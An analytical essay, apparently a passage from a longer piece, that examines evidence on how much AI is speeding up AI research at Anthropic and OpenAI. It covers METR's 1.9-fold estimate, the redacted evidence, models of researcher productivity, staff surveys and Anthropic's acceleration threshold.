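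METR didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. Adding the newer unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible.

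### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

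The true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An index of ability also has no natural unit, so whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

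When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive.

Reasoning models could also account for some of the change. Epoch AI found that they improve two to three times as fast as models without reasoning training. Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, eleven months into METR's nineteen-month comparison period. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled then and stayed constant, progress after October 2025 would look 1.4 times as fast as the comparison period's average, even if AI did none of the research. The one-time jump in ability that came with reasoning models has the opposite effect, because it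 makes progress during the comparison period look faster.

The index also consists of tasks with clear answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so scores may rise faster than ability at work that nobody can grade automatically. If half of useful work had clear answers and improved twice as fast as before, while the rest improved at the old rate, the index would show the rate of improvement doubling. The average rate across all useful work would be only 1.5 times the old one.

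#### What Anthropic redacted

METR based its conclusion on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other companies speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

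METR disclosed two other complications. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecasts.

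The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

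Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

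Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two are equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the speed of progress takes nine times as much labour if experiment compute doesn't increase. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that researchers would have to do everything ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. She calls the estimate very uncertain.

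The estimate is much lower if Anthropic also increased its experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase it, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. In Cotra's formula, if experiment compute tripled relative to its previous trend, labour would only have to triple too. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its largest training runs any faster.

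If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because the speed-up would have depended on a growing supply of chips.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as they had from 2021 to 2025. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026), in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究*, summarised other figures from the report. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with less than 10% before February 2025. On a fixed test of making programs run faster, Claude's speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year.

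In one AI safety project, agents based on Claude came up with hypotheses and ran all the experiments themselves. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. That project had a clear numerical score, which suits AI. But in records of real research, Anthropic's model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of cases, so it seems to be getting better at judgement too.

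In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes that share of the work with only high-level supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is far below Claude's share of the code because people still direct and check most of what Claude writes.

### Eight times the code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer from the eightfold increase in code how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double both research output and the amount of code, by freeing the coding half of the day for other work. The eightfold increase therefore means either that extra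 code can partly substitute for other work, or that much of the extra code has little value.

Kwa's simplest model assumes the first:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, researchers become about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. The result barely changes when Kwa assumes that code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

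It changes much more if the new code is less useful than the old. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the true figure could easily be much lower or higher. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that half of the remaining code might have very little value. The last column of the table below accounts for limited compute, using a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

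| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research with the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the rest nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Even the top row gives a smaller effect than METR's headline figure. If better algorithms supply half of all progress, making them arrive 1.8 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. However, Kwa used data from the spring and counted only the help AI gives with coding. By October the models were better, and they may also have been helping researchers decide what to try.

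Kwa's central estimate is that researchers had become about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but people answered by clicking emoji, and METR gave the result little weight.

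METR had good reason to be cautious, because its early-2025 trial had found that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since newer tools probably make developers faster. But in a February update, METR (2026) called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once. Randomised trials are therefore becoming less useful as the effect grows.

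In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

### Just below the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, reaching it requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is plausibly the cause.

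In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure, according to Brinsa. The central estimate there was just under twofold. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it, but considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

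The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, although that difference determines which side of the threshold the company is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

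Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Weeks later, in an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. Naam's comparison suggested that the agents are 80% reliable only on short tasks of about 12 minutes.

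A success rate of this kind covers only the tasks researchers choose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, so the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

Even an agent that is very good at one kind of work may not speed up a whole project much. Suppose a project needs ten hours of monitoring training runs and ten hours of writing code, and an agent saves 80% of the monitoring time and 25% of the coding time. It would save 10.5 of the 20 hours, making the project about twice as fast. If the agent then learned to do all the monitoring, the project would still take 7.5 hours, so it would be only 2.7 times as fast as without AI.

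OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR found that Anthropic's AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What a faster pace means for the gap

METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures are good evidence that AI now does a substantial amount of useful work in AI research. They are less informative about how quickly language models could become superintelligent, because a one-year average doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic's progress could have been 1.9 times as fast as before throughout the year, or it could have sped up steadily from the old pace to 2.8 times that pace. In the first case, another year at the same pace would bring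 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. In the second, another year of the same increase would bring 3.7.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

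These speed-ups come from research on language models, for which companies already have well-tested code, years of experimental results and benchmarks that measure progress. A new paradigm would start without most of these. Agents could still write code and run experiments for it, which would shorten the work. If Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years is right, researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would need about 11 person-years, and those who were ten times as productive would need three. But the speed-ups might be smaller for a new paradigm, because the hardest part of developing it might be finding ideas that nobody has had yet.

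AI could also affect when a new paradigm appears. If Anthropic's researchers now try ideas they would once have skipped, they might find a better learning method years earlier than anyone otherwise would have. The gap would then start sooner, however long it lasted.
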